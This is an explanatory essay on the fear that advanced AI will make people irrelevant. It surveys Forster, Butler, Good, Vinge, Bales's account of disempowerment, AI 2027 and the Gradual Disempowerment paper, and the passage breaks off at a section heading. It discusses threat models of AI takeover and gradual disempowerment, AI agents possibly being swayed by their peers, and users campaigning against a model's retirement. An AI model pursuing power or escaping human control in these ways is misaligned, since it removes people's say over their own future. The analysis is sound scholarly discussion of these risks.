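# The fear that advanced AI will make people irrelevant

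## What the fear is and where it comes from

Many people who think about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry that it will leave humanity alive with nothing important to do. People might be healthy, well entertained and rich by present standards, while machines made the discoveries, ran the economy and decided where the world went next. E. M. Forster imagined such a future in his story *The Machine Stops* (1909), long before anyone had built an electronic computer. A woman named Vashti lives alone in a small underground room, where a worldwide apparatus called the Machine provides food, clothes, music and hot baths at the press of a button. When she says she feels unwell, a thermometer and medicine come down from the ceiling. She knows several thousand people and gives ten-minute lectures on the history of music.

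In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", Vashti has almost no say in anything larger than her own lighting. Her bed doesn't suit her, but she doesn't complain because beds are the same size all over the world and a different size would mean altering the Machine. When the music develops a fault, she complains to a committee, which promises to forward the matter to a higher committee that takes no complaints from individuals. She sometimes asks for euthanasia after an unsuccessful lecture, and the Machine refuses because deaths may not outnumber births. Nobody alive understands the Machine as a whole. Vashti kisses its instruction book at night, and none of this troubles her much.

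### Four losses

The word "irrelevance" covers at least four things that could happen to a person in a world of very capable machines. Others may stop needing her work, she may lose her part in decisions, she may no longer understand what is going on around her, or she may stop feeling that she matters. These often happen together, but none of them necessarily leads to the others.

Being needed, having a say in decisions, understanding what is happening, and feeling that one matters do not always go together. A landowner who has lived on inherited rents since his youth does no work, so nobody needs his labor, yet he decides what his tenants may build, understands his leases, and has never doubted his own importance. A conscripted army surgeon is badly needed by the wounded, understands both the injuries and the war, and knows that her work matters, but she has no say in whether the war goes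 on or where the army sends her. A prime minister who approves a new type of nuclear reactor may not understand the physics, though the decision is his and could not go ahead without him. A doctor with severe depression can be indispensable to her patients, run her own clinic, follow every case, and still feel that she is worth nothing.

Vashti no longer makes decisions or understands what is happening, but she feels fine. A survey of her world would find that people are content, so asking people whether they feel irrelevant is a poor way to find out whether they are. She is also a spectator, in the strict sense of someone who watches important developments but can neither influence nor follow them. She lacks agency, the ability to make choices that change what happens in one's own life or in the world.

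The fear of irrelevance is separate from the fear of extinction, but the two are linked because people who no longer steer civilisation cannot protect themselves from those who do. A violent takeover by AI systems would end human influence, but people can also lose influence gradually, without any seizure of power or plot among the machines. In this process, called gradual disempowerment, even small advances in AI replace people in one social role after another. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes the paper that made the case for it. The fear is also broader than a fear of unemployment. A machinist who loses his job to a robot loses his wage, but he can look for other work, and his vote counts for as much as it did before. People who fear irrelevance imagine a world where there is no other work to look for, or where voting no longer affects how society is run. *Ten Hard Problems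 in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) lists making AI pursue human goals, coping with economic disruption, and managing the "philosophical disruptions" of living alongside AI as three different problems. Separating them is sensible, because a government could solve the income problem by sending everyone a cheque, and this would change nothing for Vashti, who has no income problem.

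### Power over and power to

Much of what people fear here is more precisely called disempowerment, the loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them, whether or not anyone takes it by force. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes kinds of disempowerment using an older distinction from political theory, between *power over* and *power to*. One person has power over another, roughly, when she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. Power to is the capacity to do a broad range of things oneself.

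Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who orders the players about with their consent and for their benefit. He calls illegitimate power over others domination. Incapacitation is his term for people losing the power to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning in it. He uses disenfranchisement for a loss at the level of the species, in which humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. A human dictator would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because one human would still influence those decisions. The claim that "people" will stay in charge could therefore be true even if most people were powerless.

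Bales uses these terms to show a gap in the argument that people must lose power if AI systems gain it. Having power *over* others means dominating them, but someone can gain power *to* achieve their goals without anyone else losing power. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, grows rich while everyone else grows healthier. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to gather power is that money, resources and technology help with almost any goal, which is a reason to expect them to gain power *to*. Defenders of the argument must therefore also show that AI systems would take resources people need, or would use their abilities to control people or to reshape the world at people's expense. Bales thinks that both could happen, especially if the systems have goals without limit in time or scale, but he regards the case for such goals as speculative.

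Two of Bales's examples concern irrelevance. In one, humanity keeps most of Earth and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People live as well as they ever did and nobody orders them about, but they have no say in most of what civilisation does. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, because that depends partly on whether it is bad. In the other example, AI is so capable that human labour is useless to it and human resistance is no threat, so it would have little reason to seek power over people. Domination of the kind Bales describes seems to require AI that is strong enough to control people but can still benefit from their work or be threatened by their resistance. Wholly irrelevant people might therefore escape domination, but Bales points out that a system that gains nothing from people also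 has one less reason to avoid harming them.

Losing one's part in decisions is roughly disenfranchisement. Bales also briefly mentions a world so complex that humans struggle to understand and shape it, which he counts as a form of disempowerment. The other two losses fit his scheme less well. People whose work is no longer needed may lose power as a result, but not being needed isn't itself a loss of power, and neither is feeling worthless.

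### From Butler to Joy

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, who later became a well-known novelist. *Darwin Among the Machines* applied the theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines, and argued that people were building the creature that would succeed man as master of the earth. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better than in his wild state. The machines would treat him kindly because they would depend on him to feed them, repair them and produce their young. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. The tone is mock-solemn, and it is hard to tell how much of the letter he meant. The people he describes have lost only the power to decide. They are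 as needed as horses were in 1863 and have about as much say, which shows that being needed is not enough to give people influence, though it may be necessary.

Forster added the fear that people would stop understanding the machines they depend on. In his story people still tend the Machine, but as they get to know their own duties better, they know less about their neighbours'. Those who understood the whole Machine have died, leaving instructions behind. A Central Committee announces changes that it does not cause. Then the apparatus that does the repairs needs repair itself, and nobody knows how to fix it. Vashti's son Kuno sees that being needed gives people little protection. He says the Machine would let them die if it could work without them.

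Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher, developed a theory of the feeling of not mattering in *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956). Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, explains that Anders's "Promethean shame" comes from encounters with machines and their products, which remind people of the limits of their own bodies. Anders thought modern man was ashamed of having been born instead of made. In a passage that Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) reprints from the writer Nicholas Carr, Anders says that only a clown would respond to a computing machine with pride in human cleverness. A normal person marvels at the machine, which "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame." People designed, built and ran every computer of the 1950s, so if Anders was right, they felt this shame while they were still needed. But the passage is a philosopher's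 observation and isn't based on a study of how people reacted.

Anders's second idea, the "Promethean gap", is that people can make more than they can imagine or feel. They can build a hydrogen bomb, but they cannot picture what it would do or mourn the people it would kill. By 1980 he was also worried about people's part in decisions, and *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II* opens with a plea that the world not go on changing without us. Dawsey, who writes as a socialist, objects that Anders blames machinery for what capitalism does with it and leaves it unclear who could resist. The objection also applies to other texts on this fear, which often use "humanity" to mean everyone at once, even though some people own the machines and others do not.

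Hannah Arendt wrote the prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958) soon after the launch of Sputnik. She thought that scientists had begun to do things nobody could properly think or talk about, because their results made sense only in mathematics. If know-how became permanently separated from thought, people would need machines to think for them and would become slaves to their own know-how. That worry is about understanding, but the prologue also discusses automation and the prospect of labourers without labour. Arendt did not consider work the highest human activity, but she feared that a society organised around it would have forgotten what freedom from work was for.

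In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good made the argument that most later versions of the fear depend on. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. Unlike the machines in Butler and Forster, Good's could do without people, even as inventors.

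Three terms in current use come close to restating Good's passage:

- *Superintelligence* is an AI system, or a collection of them, that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.
- *Recursive self-improvement* is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. It need not be dramatic. Bales points out that AI tools which merely speed up human programmers could start such a loop, and also that diminishing returns could stall it.
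- *Alignment* means getting an AI system to act on the goals and values its makers or users intend.

Good wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention provided that it was aligned, or in his terms docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He later lost confidence in this. According to the philosopher John Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, Good wrote in 1998 that international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines, and that "survival" should probably be replaced with "extinction" in his earlier claim that man's survival depended on building one early. Alignment would do a great deal to prevent takeover and extinction, but much less to prevent irrelevance, because a perfectly obedient machine that invents everything still leaves human inventors with nothing to invent.

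Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, called the runaway growth of machine intelligence "the singularity" and predicted when it would come. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected automation to confine productive work to a smaller and smaller elite before then, but he cared most about whether people would still make the decisions and understand the world. A superhuman mind might only think faster than people do, or it might also think better, and no amount of speed would turn a dog's mind into a human one. Even in his happiest scenario,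 where people have willing servants a thousand times as able as themselves, they never really understand the universe they live in.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide public with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. Despite the title, Joy worried most about extinction through technologies that copy themselves, and he wanted researchers to give some of them up. The essay's description of irrelevance comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whom Joy quoted with evident discomfort. In one of Kaczynski's scenarios, people hand decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society is too complex for humans to run and too dependent on the machines to switch them off. In the other, a small elite keeps control and no longer has any use for everyone else.

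### Three views, and what divides them

These writers relied on analogies, stories and, in Good's case, a short deduction from a strong assumption, rather than on evidence in the ordinary sense. Current debate is mainly about how the four losses connect.

One view holds that people will lose influence once they are not needed. On this view, governments and firms attend to people largely because they depend on them for work, taxes and soldiers, and will stop when AI supplies these things more cheaply, however well the systems obey their owners. A second view is that people can live well without being needed, as many children, pensioners and heirs already do. Some who lean this way would also give up a good deal of control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, that aligned AI might govern much better, and that refusing to hand over decisions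 could be a grave mistake. A third view is that people can stay in charge. Its defenders want to preserve human primacy, meaning that people and their institutions set the main direction of world affairs, and they point out that ministers and company boards already direct experts whose work they could not do themselves. Vinge would have replied that competition rewards whoever loosens the controls first, and Gray that "humanity" is not an agent that can control anything.

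These views are partly compatible. People could lose their say in the broad course of civilisation and still live well, as in Bales's example of a machine galaxy where humans keep running their own society on Earth. Much depends on whether human work will still be needed at all, whether people can keep their influence if it isn't, and whether they can direct systems whose reasoning they cannot follow. If feeling obsolete seriously harms people, a life that is comfortable in every other respect may still not be a good one.

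## How public writing presents people as spectators

Essays and journalism about superintelligence often rely on comparisons for people, such as a man asleep beside a tiger or a guest who cannot follow the conversation. They rarely argue step by step that people will become irrelevant. A comparison that fits one kind of loss may fit another badly. It may also leave out facts about AI that would change the conclusion, and a reader who likes the comparison may not notice.

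### The rabbit and the tiger

*You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, by the economist and blogger Noah Smith (2026), begins with his pet rabbit, which accidentally bit his finger while trying to move a towel. If the rabbit had been a tiger, Smith would have died. People mostly keep pets smaller and weaker than themselves so that they can train them and, if necessary, hold them down. Smith says nobody has had to think about intelligence this way because humans have been the most intelligent thing on Earth for all of recorded history. He writes that "we'll all be sleeping next to a tiger" once that ends, which he expects within a couple of years, if it hasn't happened already.

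In this picture, people lose their say in what happens. The man beside the tiger may have a job to go to in the morning, he understands well what tigers do, and his life matters to him more than ever, but he has no part in deciding whether he lives until then. Smith is a little milder in his subtitle, where he says that humanity's destiny is "(mostly) out of our hands."

Part of this applies to AI. Anyone who is safe only because another party is weak stops being safe when that party becomes strong, whether it is an animal or software. Smith's argument also doesn't require the tiger to be malicious, since the rabbit meant no harm. But nobody designed the tiger, whereas companies choose what to train their AI systems for, even if the training often goes wrong. Those systems also run on electricity that other people supply, in buildings other people own, under laws other people wrote. And because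 of people, only a few thousand tigers survive in the wild, though any one of them could kill an unarmed man. Smith could reply that people beat the tiger by being cleverer, and that they are about to lose this advantage. That is a good reply, but people also used rifles, fences and courts, which a cleverer newcomer would not own at first.

A writer in Asia Times who thinks AI is already superintelligent bets that it could take control of Earth today if it also had three things: permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of the chain that produces AI. The writer adds that people who don't want this should think about restricting at least one of the three, a kind of control that rabbits never had over humans.

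Other comparisons use ants. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Yudkowsky says that builders who put a skyscraper where an ant heap stood are not trying to kill the ants. The ants die because they don't matter to anyone, and not mattering is a different complaint from being in danger. Smith (2025) had earlier used ants to describe a failure of understanding. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, he wrote that asking what a godlike AI would do is like ants five million years ago asking what humans might do to their anthills in 2025.

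Both versions assume that the gap between people and AI would be as wide as the gap between species. In another essay, Smith reports that François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, doubts this. Chollet thinks intelligence has an upper limit, so increasing it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. If he is right, a superintelligence could be much faster and more numerous than people without surpassing them as far as they surpass ants. This is a conjecture from a series of tweets, and Smith calls it highly controversial. A simpler difference is that people, unlike ants, are building the AI and can take part in decisions about it.

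### A room full of strangers

In *Import AI 443*, a February 2026 issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic starts with the experience of walking into a conversation and not knowing what it is about. His example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which are programs that take many actions on their own. He says reading it is like reading the forum site Reddit if nine in ten of the posters were aliens pretending to be human. He expects large parts of the internet to become like this, with visitors finding a hundred thousand aliens deep in conversation, using languages the visitors don't know, discussing ideas they don't share, and trading in currencies suited to alien minds. Clark thinks people will feel "increasingly alone" there.

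The visitor no longer understands what is going on in the room, and he feels that he matters less because nobody turns round when he comes in. Nobody threatens him, and he might still be useful. Clark asks what will happen when agents start paying people to do tasks for them. People would then be needed in roughly the way Butler's horses were.

In a short story at the end of the same issue, machines post essays on subjects like the history of elevator design. Human readers find the essays harmless and even enjoy them. People work out only much later that the essays contain ways of framing an argument that change how other machines behave. The story is fiction, but it shows that spectators can stop understanding without feeling confused, because these readers follow every sentence and still miss the essays' effect on other machines.

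The unknown language is Clark's prediction. He could read the real agents' posts on Moltbook and tell his subscribers what they were about: whether agents should treat Anthropic's Claude as a god, what it is like to switch from one underlying model to another, security holes, and a lot of cryptocurrency fraud. Strangers at a party have lives of their own, but people run these agents on their own computers and can turn them off. Most people already can't follow a conversation between virologists or bond traders, which is tolerable because some humans can, and the rest can ask them.

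Clark's worry does apply when no human can follow the conversation. He proposes sending in translation agents as emissaries that report back. Someone would then have to make sure the agents stayed loyal "instead of being swayed" by conversations with what Clark calls their true peers. A person who depends on an interpreter can still negotiate, but only if he can check the interpreter.

### Aliens of our own making

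The word "alien" appears well beyond Clark's newsletter. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has used the title "An Alien Mind", and John Gray builds a whole article around the word. The article, *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* (*New Statesman*, April 2026), reviews Sebastian Mallaby's book about Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind. It opens with *Roadside Picnic*, a 1972 Soviet novel in which visitors from space stop on Earth for two days and leave without taking any interest in people. The objects they leave behind, possibly litter, seem to work miracles, and men known as stalkers enter forbidden zones to scavenge for them.

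The stalkers are brave and busy, and they may even profit, but they don't understand what they find and have no influence over whoever made it. Gray fears a superintelligence that is just as indifferent to people, but one that people will have invented. In his review, he also writes that human intelligence is "losing its scarcity value", and advises against becoming a translator, solicitor or accountant. He says that chatbots are replacing friends and therapists, and that the arrival of human-level AI will be a "metaphysical shock" because it will wear away people's sense of being special. The mildest future he mentions comes from the scientist James Lovelock, who thought that machine minds might see people roughly as people see plants, and might look after them as gardeners look after flowers.

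"Alien" is a fair word for a mind whose workings are unfamiliar even to those who trained it, but it is misleading about where that mind comes from. AI systems learn largely from what people have written, and they run in physical data centres that have owners. Gray points out that a nuclear war would probably destroy the machine minds before it destroyed humanity, because data centres need fresh water and electricity. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that AI systems are fast passing the point where humans can control them, unless he means that people could stop the machines only by ruining themselves as well. Calling AI alien also draws attention away from its makers. People can sue a company and vote out a government that fails to regulate it, but they can do neither to an alien.

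Gray also gives a reason, perhaps unintentionally, why people might still have something to decide. He objects to the idea that a superhuman machine could solve society's problems, because people disagree about what the problems are. Some see rising divorce rates as family breakdown and others see them as women's freedom, and greater intelligence can't settle which view is right. If that's right, a machine can't make human judgement redundant on such questions just by being more intelligent, though it could still overrule that judgement.

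### The researchers at their screens

*AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025 and written as a story, shows people becoming spectators at work. In the story, AI systems at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, take over more and more of the company's AI research. By June 2027, most of the human staff can no longer usefully contribute. Some don't realise this and do harm by micromanaging their teams of AIs. Others sit at their screens "watching performance crawl up, and up, and up." The best researchers still have useful ideas, but the AIs often reply immediately with a report showing that they tested the idea three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. These researchers work longer and longer hours because they know their labour will matter for only a few more months.

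The human researchers are still needed a good deal by the story's own figures, although it depicts people ceasing to be needed. Removing them completely would slow the research by 50 per cent. The AIs have made algorithmic progress ten times as fast as before, so the company would still move at about five times its old speed without the researchers. They have, however, lost the feeling that the work is theirs, and they soon lose their grasp of it too. By September they can barely follow it, and the story compares their position to that of OpenBrain's board of directors.

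A board can't do the engineers' work, but it can dismiss the chief executive, so the comparison leaves people with formal authority. How effective that authority is depends on who else has power. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, recalls that OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and he returned while most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors lost to people who had the skills and the money, and a board facing an AI workforce might be in a similar position.

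*AI 2027* is a forecast that has since been revised. A July 2025 update made the median date for an AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding a year and a half later, but kept 2027 as a serious possibility. A December correction fixed a mistake in the graph of the AI's rising abilities. Clark reports a real case that looks a little like the scene at OpenBrain. Anthropic had given more than 1,000 job applicants a take-home test in making code run faster. Claude Opus 4 did better than most of them in the same time, and Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the strongest, so the company had to write a stranger test, loosely based on programming puzzle games. People still did better with unlimited time. It was one test of one skill, but the engineers who set it saw their lead in their own speciality shrink with each new version.

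The scene is less useful for imagining what would happen to everyone else. OpenBrain's researchers can watch the progress closely. Outside the company, only a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know the full capabilities of the earlier system, Agent-2, and the British government's AI testers do not. Clark compares a firm that automates AI research to a group of time travellers accelerating away from everybody else. Most people in that situation would have nothing to watch, so they would not even be spectators.

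### Inevitable, and done by nobody

Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and is about to be handed "almost unimaginable power". He doesn't say who is handing it over, though one answer is Amodei himself, who runs Anthropic. His comparison is more hopeful than Smith's, since teenagers usually survive and gain more say over their lives. But unlike adolescence, building a data centre is something people decide to do.

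Most of these texts also leave out the people who make the decisions. Smith writes that the whole might of the world's innovation system is going into AI, and that humans may not be "in the loop" for much longer, but he doesn't mention the directors who approve the budgets or the managers who decide which checks to drop. Gray at least gives a reason for the omission. He argues that global bans are unenforceable because China and others would press on if America or Europe stopped, so there is no "we" that could halt the process. The computer scientist David Duvenaud's article in *The Guardian* also describes a change that doesn't require anyone to act maliciously.

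Gray claims that no single party can stop AI, but that doesn't mean nobody is causing it. No single driver causes a traffic jam, but every driver chose to take the car, and a city can still charge for the road. Whether governments could do something similar for AI depends on treaties and incentives, and a writer who has already called AI "inevitable" has no reason to ask. Glen Weyl and Evans, in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, also expect trouble, including "capacity without constraint", but say outright that the outcome is not inevitable.

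When insiders express alarm, readers may well conclude that if the people building AI feel helpless, everyone else must be more so. Mrinank Sharma, a safety expert, left Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", and Gray reports that Hassabis is haunted by Robert Oppenheimer, who built the atomic bomb. Insiders see new systems early, so their fear is some evidence of danger, but they are a bad example of powerlessness. Hassabis can change what his laboratory works on next month, which almost none of Mallaby's readers can do.

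Clark is more careful than his dramatic comparisons suggest, though the hundred thousand aliens are easier to remember than his caveats. He describes a July 2025 workshop on automating AI research where participants disagreed about how fast it would go, and he allows that some parts of the work may stay hard for machines and slow everything down.

### What "superhuman" leaves out

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to the terms of the whole discussion. At a conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of losing control to it, why he kept calling it superhuman. She argues that a superhuman being has more of what humans have. Superman can fly, but he also loves and grieves. Rockets fly and forklifts lift heavy things, but nobody calls them superhuman. Using the word for a system that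 solves problems quickly but feels nothing assumes that a human is "a particularly versatile task-completion machine". Employers have encouraged workers to see themselves that way since the Industrial Revolution, and people who accept the description will naturally feel worthless when a better machine arrives.

Smith uses almost the same examples to reach the opposite conclusion. A submarine doesn't paddle its fins, he says, but it goes faster than any fish, so it makes no difference whether AI thinks as people do. Vallor has the stronger argument about whether people should feel that they matter, because being slower than a machine at mathematics is no more shameful than being slower than a cheetah. Smith's point matters more for who makes the decisions, since a system with no inner life could still run a bank or an army. Vallor doesn't deny this. She agrees with Bengio that powerful, unreliable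 AI in defence and infrastructure urgently needs better governance, and says only that he could make the case without the word.

She also describes how people might become spectators without any superhuman machine. In her book *The AI Mirror*, which the magazine Comment quotes, she says that people acquire virtues by practising them, so leaving moral and political reasoning to machines leads to "moral deskilling". On this account, even a machine that judges no better than people could have this effect if it were convenient enough that they stopped judging for themselves.

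Her essay is fairly hopeful about the remedy. She borrows the philosopher Albert Borgmann's idea that people value an activity again when a device has nearly replaced it, as they did with cooking after the microwave and running outdoors after the treadmill. These are good examples of people enjoying something no one needs them to do, but they are less useful as examples of keeping power, since a revival of home cooking gives nobody control of the food industry.

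### Superintelligence as something people already belong to

Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a November 2025 talk, he applied the word to corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they can do things that humans cannot do on their own (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025). The economist Brad DeLong similarly says in *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?* (2025) that humanity already has a superintelligence, its collective brain. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), published in *Science*, makes a related argument, placing AI models in the history of earlier information systems.

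If Weyl is right, people have always lived among powers they could neither match nor fully understand. Nobody can build a modern car alone, for example. His best example is Kaizen, a method that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave workers on the line carefully chosen information about the wider process and their place in it, and the workers found ways to improve their own steps. Unlike the visitor to Clark's room, these workers knew enough to change how a car was made, even though they never learned everything about making one.

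A corporation or a church consists of people. Managers listen to workers in large part because the factory stops if they walk out, but an AI system that does the work by itself would not stop. Weyl answers that digital systems cut off from people are dangerous, because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable, and not useful, because they don't fit into how people produce things. The first claim may well be true. The second is a prediction about economics, and software is already a difficult case for it. Smith cites the co-head of Spotify, who says that the company's best developers no longer write code. They still tell the AI what to build, but they do much less of the work. Weyl is more persuasive about what engineers ought to build than about what the market will reward. In a later talk at Columbia, according to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence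 Is Already Here and It's Social*, he told the audience that "we are the superintelligence" and treated AI as a problem of democratic design.

Existing collectives are not always reassuring either. The committees that were no use to Vashti were made of people too.

### Who gains from the story

O'Sullivan, who lectures on technology and culture at University College Cork, makes the most political criticism. In a December 2025 essay, he points out that the loudest warnings come from people who are building what they warn about. He argues that the warnings help them. A company that may be making humanity's last invention can justify an enormous valuation, its founders become guardians the public cannot do without, and ordinary regulation seems petty compared with the end of the world. The prediction then attracts money and talented researchers, so it comes true partly because people believed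 it. O'Sullivan calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". Meanwhile, the Amazon worker whose handheld device times his movements gets little attention, although a law could help him now.

Some of his evidence is weaker than his argument. To show that governments care too much about speculative dangers, he cites an American executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked almost a year before the essay appeared. He also notes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. That record is a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but we can infer little from it about systems that, as Smith notes, have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved open problems in mathematics.

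The charge of self-interest is harder to judge, because someone who profits from a warning may still be right. It makes sense to check the evidence directly or ask people who don't stand to profit. Gray has no AI to sell and expects it to bring mass poverty. Smith says he doesn't work in AI, and he is hardly a natural pessimist. Boing Boing's *People get mad at writer who "loves AI"* (2025) quotes an essay in which he describes chatbots as the little robot friend he always dreamed of. Neither is wholly independent, though, because both rely partly on what companies and their employees report.

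Insiders have also said and done things that have no obvious financial benefit for them. Sharma gave up his job. Some insiders have called for slowdowns that would cost their companies money. Gray mentions an open letter of March 2023 in which more than 1,000 people asked for a pause. Elon Musk signed it, though O'Sullivan would point out that Musk also founds AI companies. A pause that binds every firm costs each one less than stopping alone, and it can even protect whichever firm is ahead. These calls are therefore evidence against the idea that the alarm is only marketing, but weaker evidence than a resignation.

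Newport's rival explanation, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, is that the companies are ideologically committed to superintelligence. He also thinks Anthropic's employees are "far too weird" to be expected to act reasonably. Profit and belief can push the same person in the same direction. But if Newport is even partly right, many insiders mean what they say, and we can't judge whether they are correct from their sincerity any more than from their salaries.

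O'Sullivan's better point, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that people who hear often enough that only engineers can handle AI fall into "learned helplessness", in which they stop trying because trying never seemed to work. He doesn't measure this, and it would be hard to separate the effect of the essays from the effect of the technology. If he is right, though, falsely describing people as spectators could turn some of them into spectators. As counterexamples, he cites unions that have negotiated limits on software that manages workers, and he remarks that citizens debate transport policy without understanding combustion engines. But those unions could bargain because employers still needed their members to turn up.

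## The view that people will lose influence once they are not needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the question of why governments, markets and customs serve ordinary people as well as they do. People steer these institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing one brand over another. They also steer them without meaning to, because the institutions stop working if people don't take part. A treasury needs taxpayers, an army needs recruits, and a folk song disappears within a generation if nobody sings it. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may well be the stronger, and that it is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

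On this view, institutions stay roughly in line with what people want because they depend on people, even if those institutions are not just. If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence weakens, and whoever runs the institutions has less reason to give people what they want. People also lose deliberate ways to exert influence, since a strike puts little pressure on an employer who doesn't need the workers. And where an institution already rewards things that are bad for people, as the market for online video rewards clickbait, AI will pursue those rewards more intensely than people did.

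### Wages and a cup of coffee

A person in a rich country can buy coffee grown, shipped and roasted by people who have never heard of her. They do this work because she pays for it, and she can pay mostly because somebody pays her for her own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, has stayed at around 60 per cent there for over a century. So people do most of the producing and, through their spending, make most of the choices about what gets produced.

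A calculator does arithmetic but leaves a person to decide what to calculate, whereas AI may do both. Firms would then pay the owners of AI instead of workers, and people who live on wages would have less say over what firms make. How far wages would fall depends partly on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other things to make it than other producers would. Comparative advantage could keep people in work even if AI did every job better. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, grants this in principle, but he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that firms may not think people are worth the trouble, much as they wouldn't want to hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour.

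Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company whose managers check every decision will lose to one that lets AI decide in seconds. An expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy a program in minutes. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for their staff, and have few such obligations for software. Even the expectation of automation reduces human competition, because a student who thinks AI will soon do accountancy has little reason to learn it. Duvenaud made a similar prediction in "Better at everything", a May 2025 article in *The Guardian*. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, he expects companies to freeze hiring while they wait for next year's better AI, and people who still have jobs to spend more and more of the day accepting AI's suggestions.

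The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, through shares or government payments, but they direct a shrinking part of a much larger economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to get food or housing because others can pay more for the land and energy. Duvenaud thinks a long and comfortable period could come first, in which people live in luxury apartments and prices fall, until the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. A family living on its own acre might then look "criminally decadent" to those who could use the sunlight falling on it to run millions of artificial minds.

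The step from the first degree to the second needs an extra assumption. An AI system that buys nothing for itself can't outbid a family for land, although its owner can. Either some AI systems must come to control money of their own, which Kulveit and colleagues think possible, or a few human owners must put building data centres ahead of feeding other people.

### Songs without singers

The paper counts beliefs and habits as culture, along with art, and treats culture somewhat as biologists treat living things. A recipe spreads because it feeds people. A harmful belief can also spread if it is catchy enough, but it dies out if it destroys the community that holds it. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he describes it, rejected violence and sex and later died out. A crusade against them also contributed to their disappearance. This limit on harmful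 ideas is crude, and it exists only because ideas have needed living people to carry them.

AI can now write, pass on and read text, so ideas could in future spread without people passing them on. The paper gives one small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, defensive and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and companies trained later models on data that included those texts. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in an unrelated model, Llama 3.1. Nobody had planned for the character to spread. Nobody came to much harm, and companies now take steps to suppress it.

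Duvenaud also cites a case from August 2025, when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o but backed down because so many users had grown attached to it. He thinks this shows that people will campaign for AI systems to have resources, and perhaps one day rights, without any system having to seize them. He doesn't count the case itself as disempowerment, because the users got what they wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and a wider audience than ever, and make remarkable work, but their cultures have little influence over the states that govern them. Human culture as a whole could likewise stay lively but lose its influence.

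This is the least developed part of the theory. The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that people who still have money will remain the main customers for films and books, so their tastes will keep shaping what AI produces. Duvenaud replies that a market for human tastes would exist, but it would be tiny compared with everything the machines exchange among themselves. That reply assumes people have already lost most of their economic power, and if they haven't, Davidson is probably right.

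### The price of a strike

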